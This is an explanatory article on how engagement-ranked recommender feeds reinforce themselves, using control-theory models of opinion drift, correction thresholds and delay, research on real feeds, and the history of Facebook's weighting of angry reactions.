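# Negative feedback as a stabiliser for engagement-optimising recommender systems

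## How an engagement-ranked feed reinforces itself, and what could correct it

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as Facebook posts, TikTok videos, songs, products or accounts to follow, for each user of an online service. Most large social platforms order these items by predicted engagement, where engagement means any action the platform can log, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share or a minute of watching. The predictions are based on users' past behaviour, which the feed itself helped to shape, so a user's slight preference or a small error in the model can grow. Engineers usually control this kind of growth in amplifiers and boilers by adding a second feedback loop that counteracts it. On a platform, the obvious signals for such a loop are rejections, such as dislikes, skips, blocks and clicks on "Not interested". Whether these signals can stabilise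 the feed depends on how the feed works and how strongly it reinforces itself.

### From log to feed and back

The cycle starts when a platform records what each user did with each item and trains a model on those records to estimate how likely a given user is to take each action on a given item. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the standard design for retrieval, the first main stage. One neural network turns what the platform knows about a user into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each item, and the closeness of the two lists indicates likely interest. Comparing the lists takes little enough computation that the platform can search an enormous catalogue and narrow it to a smaller set of candidates.

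Ranking, the second main stage, gives every candidate a score. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a guide by a working group of recommender experts, describe the traditional recipe as a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(share) + …

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Suppose, for illustration, that a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.45, so it ranks higher even though it is only a quarter as likely to be liked. Companies rarely publish their weights, though X has. After ranking, a final step usually adjusts the order, for instance to stop one source from filling the screen.

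*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video platforms. Retrieval cuts billions of videos to several million, and the 10 to 20 with the highest scores go to the user's phone. An average user gets roughly 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. The platform logs every view and swipe, then trains the model on the log again.

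That log is a poor measure of users' tastes because it records reactions only to items the feed showed. If the model underrates a user's interest in cooking, the feed shows little cooking, and the user has few chances to correct the model's estimate. A missing click may mean that the user wasn't interested or that they had no chance to click, a problem De Pasquale and colleagues call exposure bias.

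### Loops that amplify and loops that correct

In engineering, feedback means that a system's output returns to it as input. The feedback is positive when a deviation causes changes that enlarge it. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, and the cycle repeats until the hum becomes a howl. The feedback is negative when a deviation causes changes that shrink it. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room falls below that temperature and off when it rises above it. "Positive" and "negative" here refer to the direction of the change, not to whether it is good or bad.

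In everyday speech, negative feedback means a complaint, which is easy to confuse with the stabilising kind. A dislike is a negative signal, an act by which a user rejects an item. It contributes to negative feedback only if it leads the platform to lower the user's exposure, and to lower it further as the deviation grows. This can fail in several ways. The platform may record the dislike but do nothing with it, or the ranking formula may treat it like any other interaction and raise the item's score. Another important possibility is that users stop disliking items when the deviation is largest.

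### A worked example of drift

De Pasquale and colleagues give a small model of the reinforcing loop. Let x, between 0 and 1, stand for a user's interest in one kind of content, say political news. At each step the feed shows content of strength r, and the user's interest moves a little towards it:

x(t+1) = (1 − a) · x(t) + a · r(t)

The number a determines how strongly each recommendation influences the user. A feed that gives people more of what they already lean towards sets r = 1 when x is above 0.5, and r = 0 otherwise.

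If a = 0.1, a user who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.64 and then 0.676, with each step removing a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. After 30 steps that distance has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.017, so the user is at about 0.98. A user who starts at 0.4 falls to about 0.02 in the same way. The two users started only 0.2 apart and end up almost as far apart as the scale allows, although the rule has no built-in preference for extremes.

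The simplest way to limit the drift is to add randomness. With probability ε, the feed ignores the user's leaning and shows an item drawn at random from the whole range. At ε = 0.2, a user above the middle settles around 0.9 on average instead of 1. Randomness doesn't reverse the drift, because at any ε below 1 a user slightly above 0.5 still moves upward on average. De Pasquale and colleagues took engagement as proportional to x · r and simulated 100 users over 30 steps, 200 times for each setting. They found that more randomness reduced both polarisation and engagement. (Their measure is rough at the low end. A user at 0.4 yields no engagement when r = 0 and some when r = 1, so a platform that maximised x · r would show r = 1 to everybody.) They also point out that real engagement is more complicated, since people react to things that offend or enrage them.

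Other models give similar results. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) offered an early theory that distinguished echo chambers from filter bubbles and suggested ways to slow the degeneration. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, studied an algorithm that treats users' tastes as fixed while its recommendations are changing them. The more the algorithm relied on what it had learned instead of trying alternatives, the more it could polarise users.

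All of this depends on a, which measures how strongly recommendations influence people. If that influence is very weak, nothing drifts, and we can't determine its strength through algebra.

### What a corrective loop needs

A heating system with a thermostat has a thermometer, a set temperature, and a heater strong and quick enough to correct the temperature. A corrective loop on a feed likewise needs a target, a sensor that measures deviation from it, enough gain (the size of the response to a deviation of a given size), and little delay. The gain required depends on the strength of the reinforcing loop and on the delay.

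Because ranking changes take time to show their full effect, a company that judged a correction by two weeks of engagement figures could easily remove one that was working. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a collection of lessons from industry, estimates that a ranking change on social media takes around a month to show half of its long-term effect on the number of daily users. It also describes a Facebook experiment that gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer terms for content quality. Such terms tend to work against predicted engagement, so removing them should have looked profitable, but after two years the group was less active overall.

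The target is the hardest part to choose, and there are three serious candidates.

One possible target for the loop is what the user wants at the moment. Many signals can measure this, such as a swipe after one second, a video watched to the end, or a quick dislike. Moehring and colleagues class many such signals as relatively impulsive and effortless, and often as relatively ambiguous too. The drift example shows a deeper problem. Suppose users reject items in proportion to the gap between r and x. When the user's preference is at 0.6, the gap is 0.4 and rejections are common. At 0.98, the gap is 0.02 and rejections are rare. What the user wants at the moment has shifted, so a loop steering towards it registers no error. Such a loop can correct wrong guesses about what someone wants now, but it cannot detect that their wants have drifted.

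The second candidate is the user's considered preference, meaning what the person would endorse on reflection. Moehring and colleagues define "long-term user value" in nearly these terms, as outcomes that fit people's deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations. Engagement is a weak sensor for it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) analysed the feeds of 715 American X users and called engagement behaviour at best an indirect proxy for users' stated values. Surveys and settings that people change on purpose are better sensors, but they take effort, so they will give far fewer readings. Considered preferences can presumably drift as well, only more slowly.

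The third is a standard set by someone other than the user, such as a minimum share of the feed for each viewpoint or a ceiling on exposure to some kind of content. De Pasquale and colleagues write the minimum share as a constraint on ranking. The feed must give each group of items at least a fixed amount of exposure, with higher positions counting for more, and the ranking stays as relevant as possible within that limit. This should reduce engagement less than random items do, because the system can look for an unfamiliar viewpoint that still suits the user in other respects. Exposure is easy to measure because the platform knows what it showed, even when users give no feedback. People can still dispute who should set the standard and what gives them the right to do so.

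### How much drift real feeds cause

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, divided the loop into three links: what people engage with changes what the feed shows, what the feed shows changes what they think, and what they think changes what they engage with. They judged that each link probably exists, though its effects are often small and depend on context, and they knew of no study of a recommender's real users that had demonstrated the whole loop. They also expected any loop to level off, because people have limited time, friends and family influence them too, and many platforms diversify their feeds on purpose.

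Part of the confusion comes from treating three separate claims as one. A feed might change someone's interests, meaning what they choose to watch, it might change their opinions, or it might direct more attention to items that are already popular. The third could happen without changing anyone's mind.

It is well established that a feed adapts to the interests a user's behaviour suggests. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 audits with sock-puppet accounts, which are automated accounts that researchers use to test a platform. The researchers fed each account Democratic or Republican videos, collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks, and found systematic partisan differences in what the accounts then received. Because automated accounts have no interests that could shift, this is evidence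 only about exposure. The effect of past viewing can also fade. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier YouTube experiment in which accounts with an extremist viewing history switched to moderate videos, and the old history soon stopped affecting their recommendations.

The most striking evidence from real people comes from a Chinese platform, studied by Luo and colleagues, whose attempt to get its users to sleep more backfired. For about a week in spring 2022, it added a small bonus to the ranking scores of short clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The bonus applied to a random tenth of users, between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until a user had received one clip. Use in those hours rose by 14.75% relative to the control group, and total use rose by 2.18%. The mix of videos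 also shifted towards games and anime and away from books and current affairs, and these changes lasted through the following eight weeks. Luo and colleagues propose that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, that their reactions to the clips revealed this, and that the next model updates adjusted their recommendations accordingly. The campaign had an outside target, but it was not a corrective loop, because the bonus did not depend on whether people were going to bed.

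The episode is mixed evidence of drift. One extra video among hundreds had effects that lasted two months, which Luo and colleagues call unusually large for so slight a change. For users who saw a clip because of the bonus, the estimated rise in night use is 93%, a surprisingly large effect for less than thirty seconds of video. But the weekly gap in night use shrank from 13.8% during the campaign to 3.6% eight weeks later, whereas a runaway loop would have widened it. And if the explanation is right, the campaign uncovered an interest that was already there.

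Most of the evidence over longer periods comes from simulations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real purchase histories on Amazon and listening histories on Last.fm, a music service. Simulated users then chose partly from recommendations and partly for themselves, while the recommender retrained at intervals. At a fixed reliance on recommendations, the variety of each user's consumption fell over time under every algorithm tested. Comparing only the end states had suggested the opposite, that users who rely more on recommendations consume more variety. Some of the narrowing may come from how the simulated users were set up, since 40% of the options they considered on their own came from their past favourites and another 40% from general bestsellers.

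The same simulations often concentrated demand on fewer items, though the result varied with the algorithm and the market. The field studies that Barlacchi and colleagues review conflict. Some report that recommendations widen individual choice while concentrating total demand, and others that they narrow individual choice. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts that the same users would get from the algorithmic feed and from the chronological one. The algorithmic posts had 13,212 likes on average and the chronological ones 2,781. This gap fits a rich-get-richer loop, but a snapshot can't show how much of it arose because the algorithm promoted those posts and how much because it picked posts that people already liked.

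Effects on opinions have been tested most carefully, and they are the weakest. Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos and chose each next one from four recommendations. Some participants saw three recommendations that shared the slant of the video just watched and one that didn't, while others saw an even split. The slanted mix raised the share of own-side videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Almost every estimated effect on their opinions was indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of increasingly extreme videos, and the escalation made no detectable difference.

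These results are strong evidence against the idea that a feed radicalises people in an afternoon. They are much weaker evidence about slow drift, because the average session lasted 23 minutes and the loop ran at most four times. In the drift model, x can represent opinion and r each chosen video, coded as 0 or 1. With a held at 0.1, a difference of 6 to 12 points in what people watch produces an opinion gap of only 0.02 to 0.04 after four rounds, which is about the smallest effect these experiments could reliably detect. Over months, the same a would shift people's opinions substantially.

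Longer experiments have since found small effects. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party allegiance and affective polarisation (warmth towards one's own party compared with the other) did not change. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of these attitudes, which matches the null results of earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram. This is probably because the algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from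 the others in ways the researchers could not measure. If the account-following explanation holds, a feedback loop's effects can persist after the loop is broken, so a correction has to reverse existing effects as well as prevent new ones. It is less clear that the algorithm reinforced each user's own leaning. It raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for everyone else, which looks more like a steady push in one direction.

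*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ranking feeds by standards other than engagement could push the other way. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 desktop users. Five alternative rankings promoted, for example, posts likely to appeal across party lines or news from credible outlets, while a control group kept the platforms' own order. Pooled, the alternatives lowered affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap in participants' warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, whereas it had grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and rose by 0.32 on X, so the platforms lost very little of users' time, although participants reported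 slightly worse experiences.

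## A mathematical model of how strong the correction must be

The drift example has a reinforcing loop with nothing to oppose it, so it doesn't show how strong a correction must be. Control engineers usually approach this kind of question by writing everything the controller should achieve or avoid as a single cost, finding the policy that minimises the total cost, and checking whether the system settles under that policy. Mariano and Frasca applied this method to a recommender in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (March 2026) and derived a minimum strength for the correction.

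### The model

An opinion in this model is a number x. Zero is neutral, the sign gives the side the user takes, and a larger number means a more extreme view. A recommendation u is the stance of the content on the same scale. For one user and one topic, the opinion changes at the rate

dx/dt = −a · (x − x₀) + (u − x)

The first term pulls the user towards x₀, the belief they would hold without the platform, with strength a. The second pulls them towards whatever the feed shows. In the full model, friends also influence one another, and an opinion on one topic can affect opinions on others. The model's assumptions guarantee that opinions settle without the recommendation term, so if they don't settle, the recommendations are the cause.

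The platform chooses u at every moment to keep a running cost low. Engagement lowers the cost by w · x · u, which is large when the user and the content take the same side and both take it strongly. Extreme opinions raise the cost, and so do opinions that have moved away from what the user would think without recommendations, and heavy exposure to strongly slanted content. (Another penalty, for showing friends very different things, drops out when there is only one user.) Mariano and Frasca square each of these quantities, so a deviation twice as large costs four times as much. If x₀ is 0, the two penalties on opinions both multiply x², and their weights add up to a single number q. With r as the weight on exposure, the cost at each moment is

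q·x² − w·x·u + r·u²

### The threshold

Completing the square separates what the platform controls directly from what it doesn't:

q·x² − w·x·u + r·u² = r·(u − wx/2r)² + (q − w²/4r)·x²

The first term on the right is never negative, and the platform can bring it to zero by showing u = wx/2r. The best policy then depends on the sign of q − w²/4r. If q is larger than w²/4r, any departure from neutral raises the platform's cost, so the lowest-cost policy brings the user back to neutral. If q is smaller, the platform can lower its cost by making the user more extreme.

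Because w is squared, doubling the engagement weight quadruples the penalty needed. With r = 1, an engagement weight of 6 requires q to be above 9, and a weight of 12 requires q to be above 36. Doubling r only halves the required q. A company that keeps raising its engagement weights but leaves its penalties unchanged will therefore use up its safety margin faster than the increase in weights suggests.

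In one of Mariano and Frasca's examples, a user has opinions on two unrelated topics, both with w = 6, r = 1 and a = 1. The penalty q is 10 on one topic and 8 on the other, just above and just below the threshold of 9. Where q is 10, the platform's best policy is to show content about 0.59 times as strong as the user's own opinion, and the opinion halves roughly every half unit of time. Where q is 8, the platform can show u = 3x, content three times as strong as the user's opinion. The opinion then changes at the rate −2x + 3x = x, so it grows exponentially. The cost at each moment is 8x² − 18x² + 9x² = −x², so the platform's own measure of cost keeps falling as the user becomes more extreme.

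(The paper describes the q = 8 case as having a lowest possible cost that no policy reaches. This is true only if opinions have to return to neutral in the end. If they may run away, the cost falls forever and there is no lowest value.)

With many users and topics, each combination of user and topic has its own weights and must satisfy its own version of the inequality, at least when there is no penalty on differences between friends. Satisfying it on average is not enough, because a single topic with a high engagement weight can become unstable while the others settle. Mariano and Frasca also give a quick conservative test that compares the smallest penalties anywhere in the system with the largest engagement weight.

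Meeting the inequality guarantees that opinions settle when the platform pursues its objective, but opinions can also settle when the inequality isn't met. For example, suppose w = 2, r = 1, a = 1 and q = 0.9, slightly below the threshold of 1. The platform's best policy then shows content about 5% stronger than the user's opinion, and the user's own beliefs still pull them back to neutral.

### What can go wrong below it

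*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, July 2026) extends the model and describes five ways a design can fail once it loses that assurance.

The clearest failure is when an optimal policy exists but opinions run away under it. A perfect optimiser would then produce the outcome the penalties were meant to prevent.

A subtler problem is that the cost can have a lower bound that no policy can reach, so every policy can be slightly improved and none is optimal. The July paper replaces the March example of this with new numbers, for which the result does hold (w = 4, r = 1, a = 2 and q = 3, against a threshold of 4). The platform gets closer to the bound by letting the opinion return to neutral more slowly, but it loses the advantage altogether if it holds the opinion still forever.

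Trouble can also occur exactly at the threshold. With w = 6, r = 1 and q = 9, showing u = 3x has zero cost at every moment, whether the user is moderate or extreme. No policy can have a negative total cost, so this one is optimal, yet under it the opinion grows without limit when a = 1.

The remaining two failures appear when users have beliefs of their own, so that x₀ is no longer 0. In some cases, no steady policy exists in the usual form of a fixed response to the user's opinion plus a constant. In others, the policy exists but the earlier instability remains. Mariano and Frasca illustrate this instability with ten users who all influence one another equally. The differences between the users settle, but their average opinion on one of two topics diverges. A platform that measured polarisation as disagreement between users would not detect this divergence.

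### Where dislikes would fit

The July paper also adds a penalty c · (u − x)² for content far from the user's current opinion. This is the closest the model comes to a dislike, if people reject items more often the further those items are from their own views. For one user, the condition becomes

q + c > (w + 2c)² / 4(r + c)

which rearranges to

4qr − w² + 4c · (q + r − w) > 0

So the new penalty helps meet the condition only if q + r is larger than w. In the example with w = 6, r = 1 and q = 8, any c above 1/3 restores the guarantee. If q were 4, no value of c would restore it.

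A large enough c can still steady the user without the guarantee, but it relies on the user's outside beliefs. To hold someone at an extreme opinion x against those beliefs, the feed has to show content of strength (1 + a) · x. The gap between the content and the opinion is then a · x, and the penalty for it is c · a² · x². With w = 6, r = 1, a = 1 and no penalty on opinions, the platform gains from extreme opinions unless c exceeds 8.

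If a is 0, the gap disappears. The feed can keep the user at any extreme by matching their opinion exactly, so the user has nothing to dislike. The same weakness appeared in the drift example, where rejections became rare once the user's taste had moved. This suggests that dislikes can keep a user from drifting only to the extent that something outside the feed is already pulling them back.

### When the correction comes late

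Mariano and Frasca's platform knows each opinion exactly and responds at once. A real platform has to collect signals and retrain its models first, so it responds to a deviation that has since changed. An illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let e be the deviation from the target, and suppose it grows by 20% per step if nobody intervenes. The platform subtracts k times the deviation it measured one step earlier:

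e(t+1) = 1.2 · e(t) − k · e(t−1)

The deviation shrinks to zero only if the gain k is between 0.2 and 1. The table starts with a deviation of 1 at step 0.

| Gain k | Step 0 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.65 | 2.03 | 2.51 | 3.09 | steady growth |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.01 | swings that die out |
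| 1.1 | 1 | 0.34 | −1.47 | 0.70 | 1.24 | −1.80 | swings that grow |

At k = 0.1, the correction is too weak to cancel the growth, and the deviation eventually rises by about 11% per step. At k = 0.5, the deviation overshoots slightly and then settles. At k = 1.1, the platform keeps correcting strongly after the deviation has gone, which creates a larger deviation in the opposite direction.

Without the delay, any k between 0.2 and 2.2 would work. The upper limit falls to 1 if the measurement is one step old, and to about 0.57 if it is two steps old. Once the measurement is five steps old, no value of k works. Increasing k can't make up for the delay, and beyond a certain point it makes things worse.

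Whether a correction is late depends on how fast the deviation grows. A step here is the time an uncorrected deviation takes to grow by a fifth. If opinions take years to drift that far, a platform can take a month to measure them. But a surge of attention to one video may grow by a fifth within minutes, and a correction based on the next day's data would be useless or harmful.

### Why random variety is a different remedy

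Random diversification involves no feedback, because the random share of the feed is the same however far a user has drifted. In the drift example, making 20% of the feed random moved the resting point only from 1 to 0.9. Users who start at 0.55 and 0.7 both end up around 0.9, and keeping either near 0.6 would take a feed that was 80% random.

A feed can instead start at r = 1 and lower r by 4 units for every unit the user drifts above 0.6. A user who starts at 0.6 gets the usual feed at first, then milder content as they drift, and settles at 0.68. Simple proportional controllers generally leave a small error like this 0.08, and a higher gain would shrink it. However, the platform has to know where the user is and where they ought to be. Randomness requires neither, so it may still be the better choice for a company that can't measure drift or doesn't trust its target.

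Both remedies reduce engagement in this model. Simulations by De Pasquale and colleagues trace the trade-off for randomness as a curve. In the model at rest, showing 20% random content shrinks the gap between users above and below the middle from 1 to 0.8 and lowers the engagement of users above the middle by 19%. The best point on such a curve can't be chosen on technical grounds alone, because it depends on how much engagement the company will give up for less polarisation.

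### Controllers that don't know people's opinions

The shape of that curve depends heavily on why people click. In *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) designed a controller for a platform that sees only clicks, and tested it on 15 simulated users. Eight of them clicked most on extreme content that matched their side. The other seven clicked on anything close to their own opinion, whether moderate or extreme. When the researchers put more weight on reducing polarisation, polarisation fell and clicks declined only slightly. They attribute the small decline in clicks to the seven users who were happy with moderate content, and expect a larger one if everyone preferred extremes.

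The controller has to estimate information that Mariano and Frasca assume the platform already has. A neural network estimates each user's opinion from their click rate. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy readings, estimates how a recommendation to one user affects the others. The controller then adjusts each recommendation slightly in the direction that should improve the balance of clicks and polarisation, and holds it fixed for 60 time steps while opinions settle and clicks accumulate. Correcting this slowly deals with the delay problem, and it is reasonable here because Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that opinions settle under any fixed recommendation. A deviation that kept growing during the wait would be harder to handle.

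The controller achieved a polarisation cost about 9.3% lower and about 1.3% more clicks than a version that treated every user in isolation, so knowing who influences whom helped even at this scale. However, the controller can rely on clicks alone only after its neural network has learned from 500 trial runs, and every user has to state their opinion at the end of each run. In practice, the platform would be surveying users and then using clicks to estimate the opinions it lacked.

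Large networks pose another difficulty because the best policy in Mariano and Frasca's model generally uses everyone's opinion to choose each person's recommendations. In September 2026, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) presented controllers that use only information from a user's own group and the groups connected to it. Mariano and Frasca simulated 20 users with opinions on three topics, and designed the local controllers to reach the same resting point as the controller with full information, though by different paths. The combined penalties on opinions and mismatch totalled 2.2, well above the roughly 0.53 that the July condition required. The simulation is evidence that local information can be enough well inside the safe region, but it provides little evidence about a platform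 that puts engagement first.

### Users who steady themselves

A correction could also come from users. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who notice that a platform is changing their opinion and respond by opening less of what it recommends. In the model, a user's opinion moves towards the content when they click on it and back towards their original view when they don't.

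In the main example, opinions run from −1 to 1. The user starts at −1 and the platform always recommends content at +1. Someone who opens everything ends up at about +0.38, on the other side of the issue. Someone who steadily cuts their use to nothing returns to −1 and gets no further benefit from the platform. The adaptive user checks their opinion after every eight recommendations, and opens three fewer in the next round if it is still more than 0.1 from where it began.

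This last policy is a true negative feedback loop, with the user's original opinion as its target. Of the three policies, it gave the user the highest benefit, defined as enjoyment of content minus a penalty for drift. With the paper's numbers, the adaptive user ends up opening two of every eight items. They finish each round very near −1, but swing to about +0.3 along the way because they check their drift only at the end of the round. One click moves this user more than half the width of the scale, so the size of the swings isn't realistic, but any loop that checks too rarely has a similar problem. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also show that a user who cares much more about content than about drift does at least as well by opening everything.

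The platform earns most from users who open everything and least from those who leave. If it ranks by engagement, it would have a reason to respond, perhaps with content that's harder to resist, but the mathematical results assume that it never changes its recommendation. In simulations where it occasionally made a random recommendation, the users who were still clicking drifted suddenly, and the adaptive ones cut back further. The model also assumes that people remember their original opinion and notice how far they have moved from it, which is difficult if the drift is slow.

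### How far the assumptions hold

Mariano and Frasca acknowledge that their model assumes a platform that knows every opinion and every social tie, and that can recommend content of any strength. With a = 1, the feed pushes an opinion outward only if its content is more than twice as strong as the user's own view. If the scale ended at 1, the feed could not push any opinion past 0.5. Instability would then mean a drift that stops at a limit instead of the exponential runaway in the equations. Such a drift is closer to what one would expect of real people.

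The clear threshold also depends on the engagement reward and the penalties both growing with the square of the opinion, so that whichever is larger for a mild opinion is also larger for an extreme one. If a penalty grew with the fourth power instead, it would eventually exceed the reward, and the question would be how far people drifted before then. A penalty that grew only in proportion to the opinion would eventually fall below the reward, whatever its weight.

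The most doubtful assumption is the measure of engagement. The product x · u can be split up:

w·x·u = (w/2) · [x² + u² − (u − x)²]

The last part rewards the platform for showing content close to the user's opinion. The first two reward it when users and content are extreme. If engagement depended on closeness alone, the cost could never fall below zero, and there would be no threshold to meet at any engagement weight. The danger in the model comes entirely from the assumption that extreme users who see extreme content engage the most. This may be true of politics on some platforms, but it seems much less likely for cooking.

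People also engage with content they oppose. In the equations, a user who clicks mostly on content that enrages them has a negative w. The threshold stays the same, since it depends on w squared, but the feed now gets the most engagement by showing the other side's content. The model assumes that people move towards what they see, so it predicts that this feed would make them more moderate. That is hard to believe, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues list repulsion, where content pushes people away from its own position, among the features future models should include.

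## Facebook's angry reaction: displeasure counted as engagement

In Mariano and Frasca's model, engagement improves the platform's objective whatever the user's reason for engaging. Facebook's ranking formula had the same property, and for about three years it counted even "angry" reactions as engagement. In 2016 the company added five reactions to its "like" button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017, each of these counted as much as five likes when Facebook ordered people's feeds. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported this in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a *Washington Post* article based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had disclosed.

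Facebook reasoned that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like, so it probably means the post made a stronger impression. That is plausible, but the impression can be negative.

### How objections increased reach

The five points became part of a larger scale, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which Facebook built in little over a month at the end of 2017, when likes, comments and reshares were falling. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the launch values: 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a comment of about five words or more. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people in each interaction were.

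To choose these values, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write after getting extra likes or comments. Both methods measure what a response is worth to the people exchanging it, not whether readers were glad to have seen the post.

As a simplified example of the effect on ranking, suppose Facebook predicts that 100 of every 1,000 viewers will press a reaction button on each of two posts. It predicts 90 likes and 10 angry reactions for post A, and 50 of each for post B.

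| Points per angry reaction | When | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2017 to 2018 | 140 | 300 |
| 4 | 2018 to 2020 | 130 | 250 |
| 1.5 | 2020 | 105 | 125 |
| 0 | from autumn 2020 | 90 | 50 |

Post B stays ahead until an angry reaction is worth less than a like, so the first two cuts wouldn't have changed the order of these posts. If the angry users would otherwise have scrolled past, any weight above zero helps the post they object to.

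This is the opposite of what a corrective loop needs. When the feed shows an infuriating post and people object, the formula gives similar posts more reach. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged users in a public comment to use the angry reaction to show that they disliked something, which would have led the feed to show them more of it.

At launch, a written complaint of five words or more earned six times as many points as an angry face. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" that drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook in 2018 that the new ranking rewarded divisive material and that his staff felt pressure to produce it. In the example,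 if five of post B's angry readers each also write a comment worth 30 points, B outscores A by 200 to 90 even when the angry face earns no points.

Political parties noticed too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. The party had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for its own behaviour, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India.

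### What the anger was attached to

Facebook's staff suspected early on that favouring controversial posts would also favour spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, and toxic political posts. "Haha" and "wow" reactions were also more common on toxic content and misinformation.

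But angry reactions were relatively rare. According to a 2020 document, Facebook users left 429 million of them a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that "love" must therefore have had far more influence on which posts Facebook promoted. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the *Post* for focusing on anger when all five new reactions had the same weight.

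Both objections are fair for Facebook as a whole. At five points each, a week's angry reactions would total about 2.1 billion points, compared with 55 billion for "love" reactions. But a feed ranks posts against each other, so a signal that is rare overall can still determine the order where it is concentrated. Angry reactions were concentrated on some of the worst political and health content.

### From five points to zero

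In 2018, Facebook first cut the weight of each reaction, to four likes. In April 2019 it introduced a mechanism to demote posts that drew disproportionate anger. In principle this was a corrective loop, but it is unclear from the documents how or where Facebook used it, or what effect it had. Meanwhile, the main formula still added four points for every angry reaction.

Some of Facebook's demotions worked by halving a post's score. In the example, that would take post B from 250 to 125, just below post A's 130. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while a few posts scored as much as a billion. Half a billion is still enough to reach the top of a feed, so cutting scores by a fixed proportion was too weak a correction for the highest-scoring posts.

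Another approach was to reduce the effect of angry reactions on ranking. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list an internal test that used "p(anger)", apparently the predicted probability of an angry reaction, for this purpose.

From July 2019, staff circulated proposals to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at four points because they seemed safer. Executives declined to give different emotions different values, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out".

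Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. This undermined the original case for the points, which was that people valued the feedback. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it decided to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Metz dates the announcement to 15 September, with the change planned for around 1 October. A planning document from July shows that the final choice was between 0 and 0.5, and that the team had asked communications staff which was more "externally defendable".

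Facebook decided to stop rewarding angry content about 17 months after first demoting it, which is a long delay for a correction that mainly required changing one number.

After the change, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". According to one document, users' activity on Facebook was unaffected, which makes sense if angry reactions supplied only a small part of the total score. These results are encouraging, but the press accounts give no effect sizes. The same overhaul also removed points for single-character comments, which had counted as 15 likes each, and some of the improvement may have come from that.

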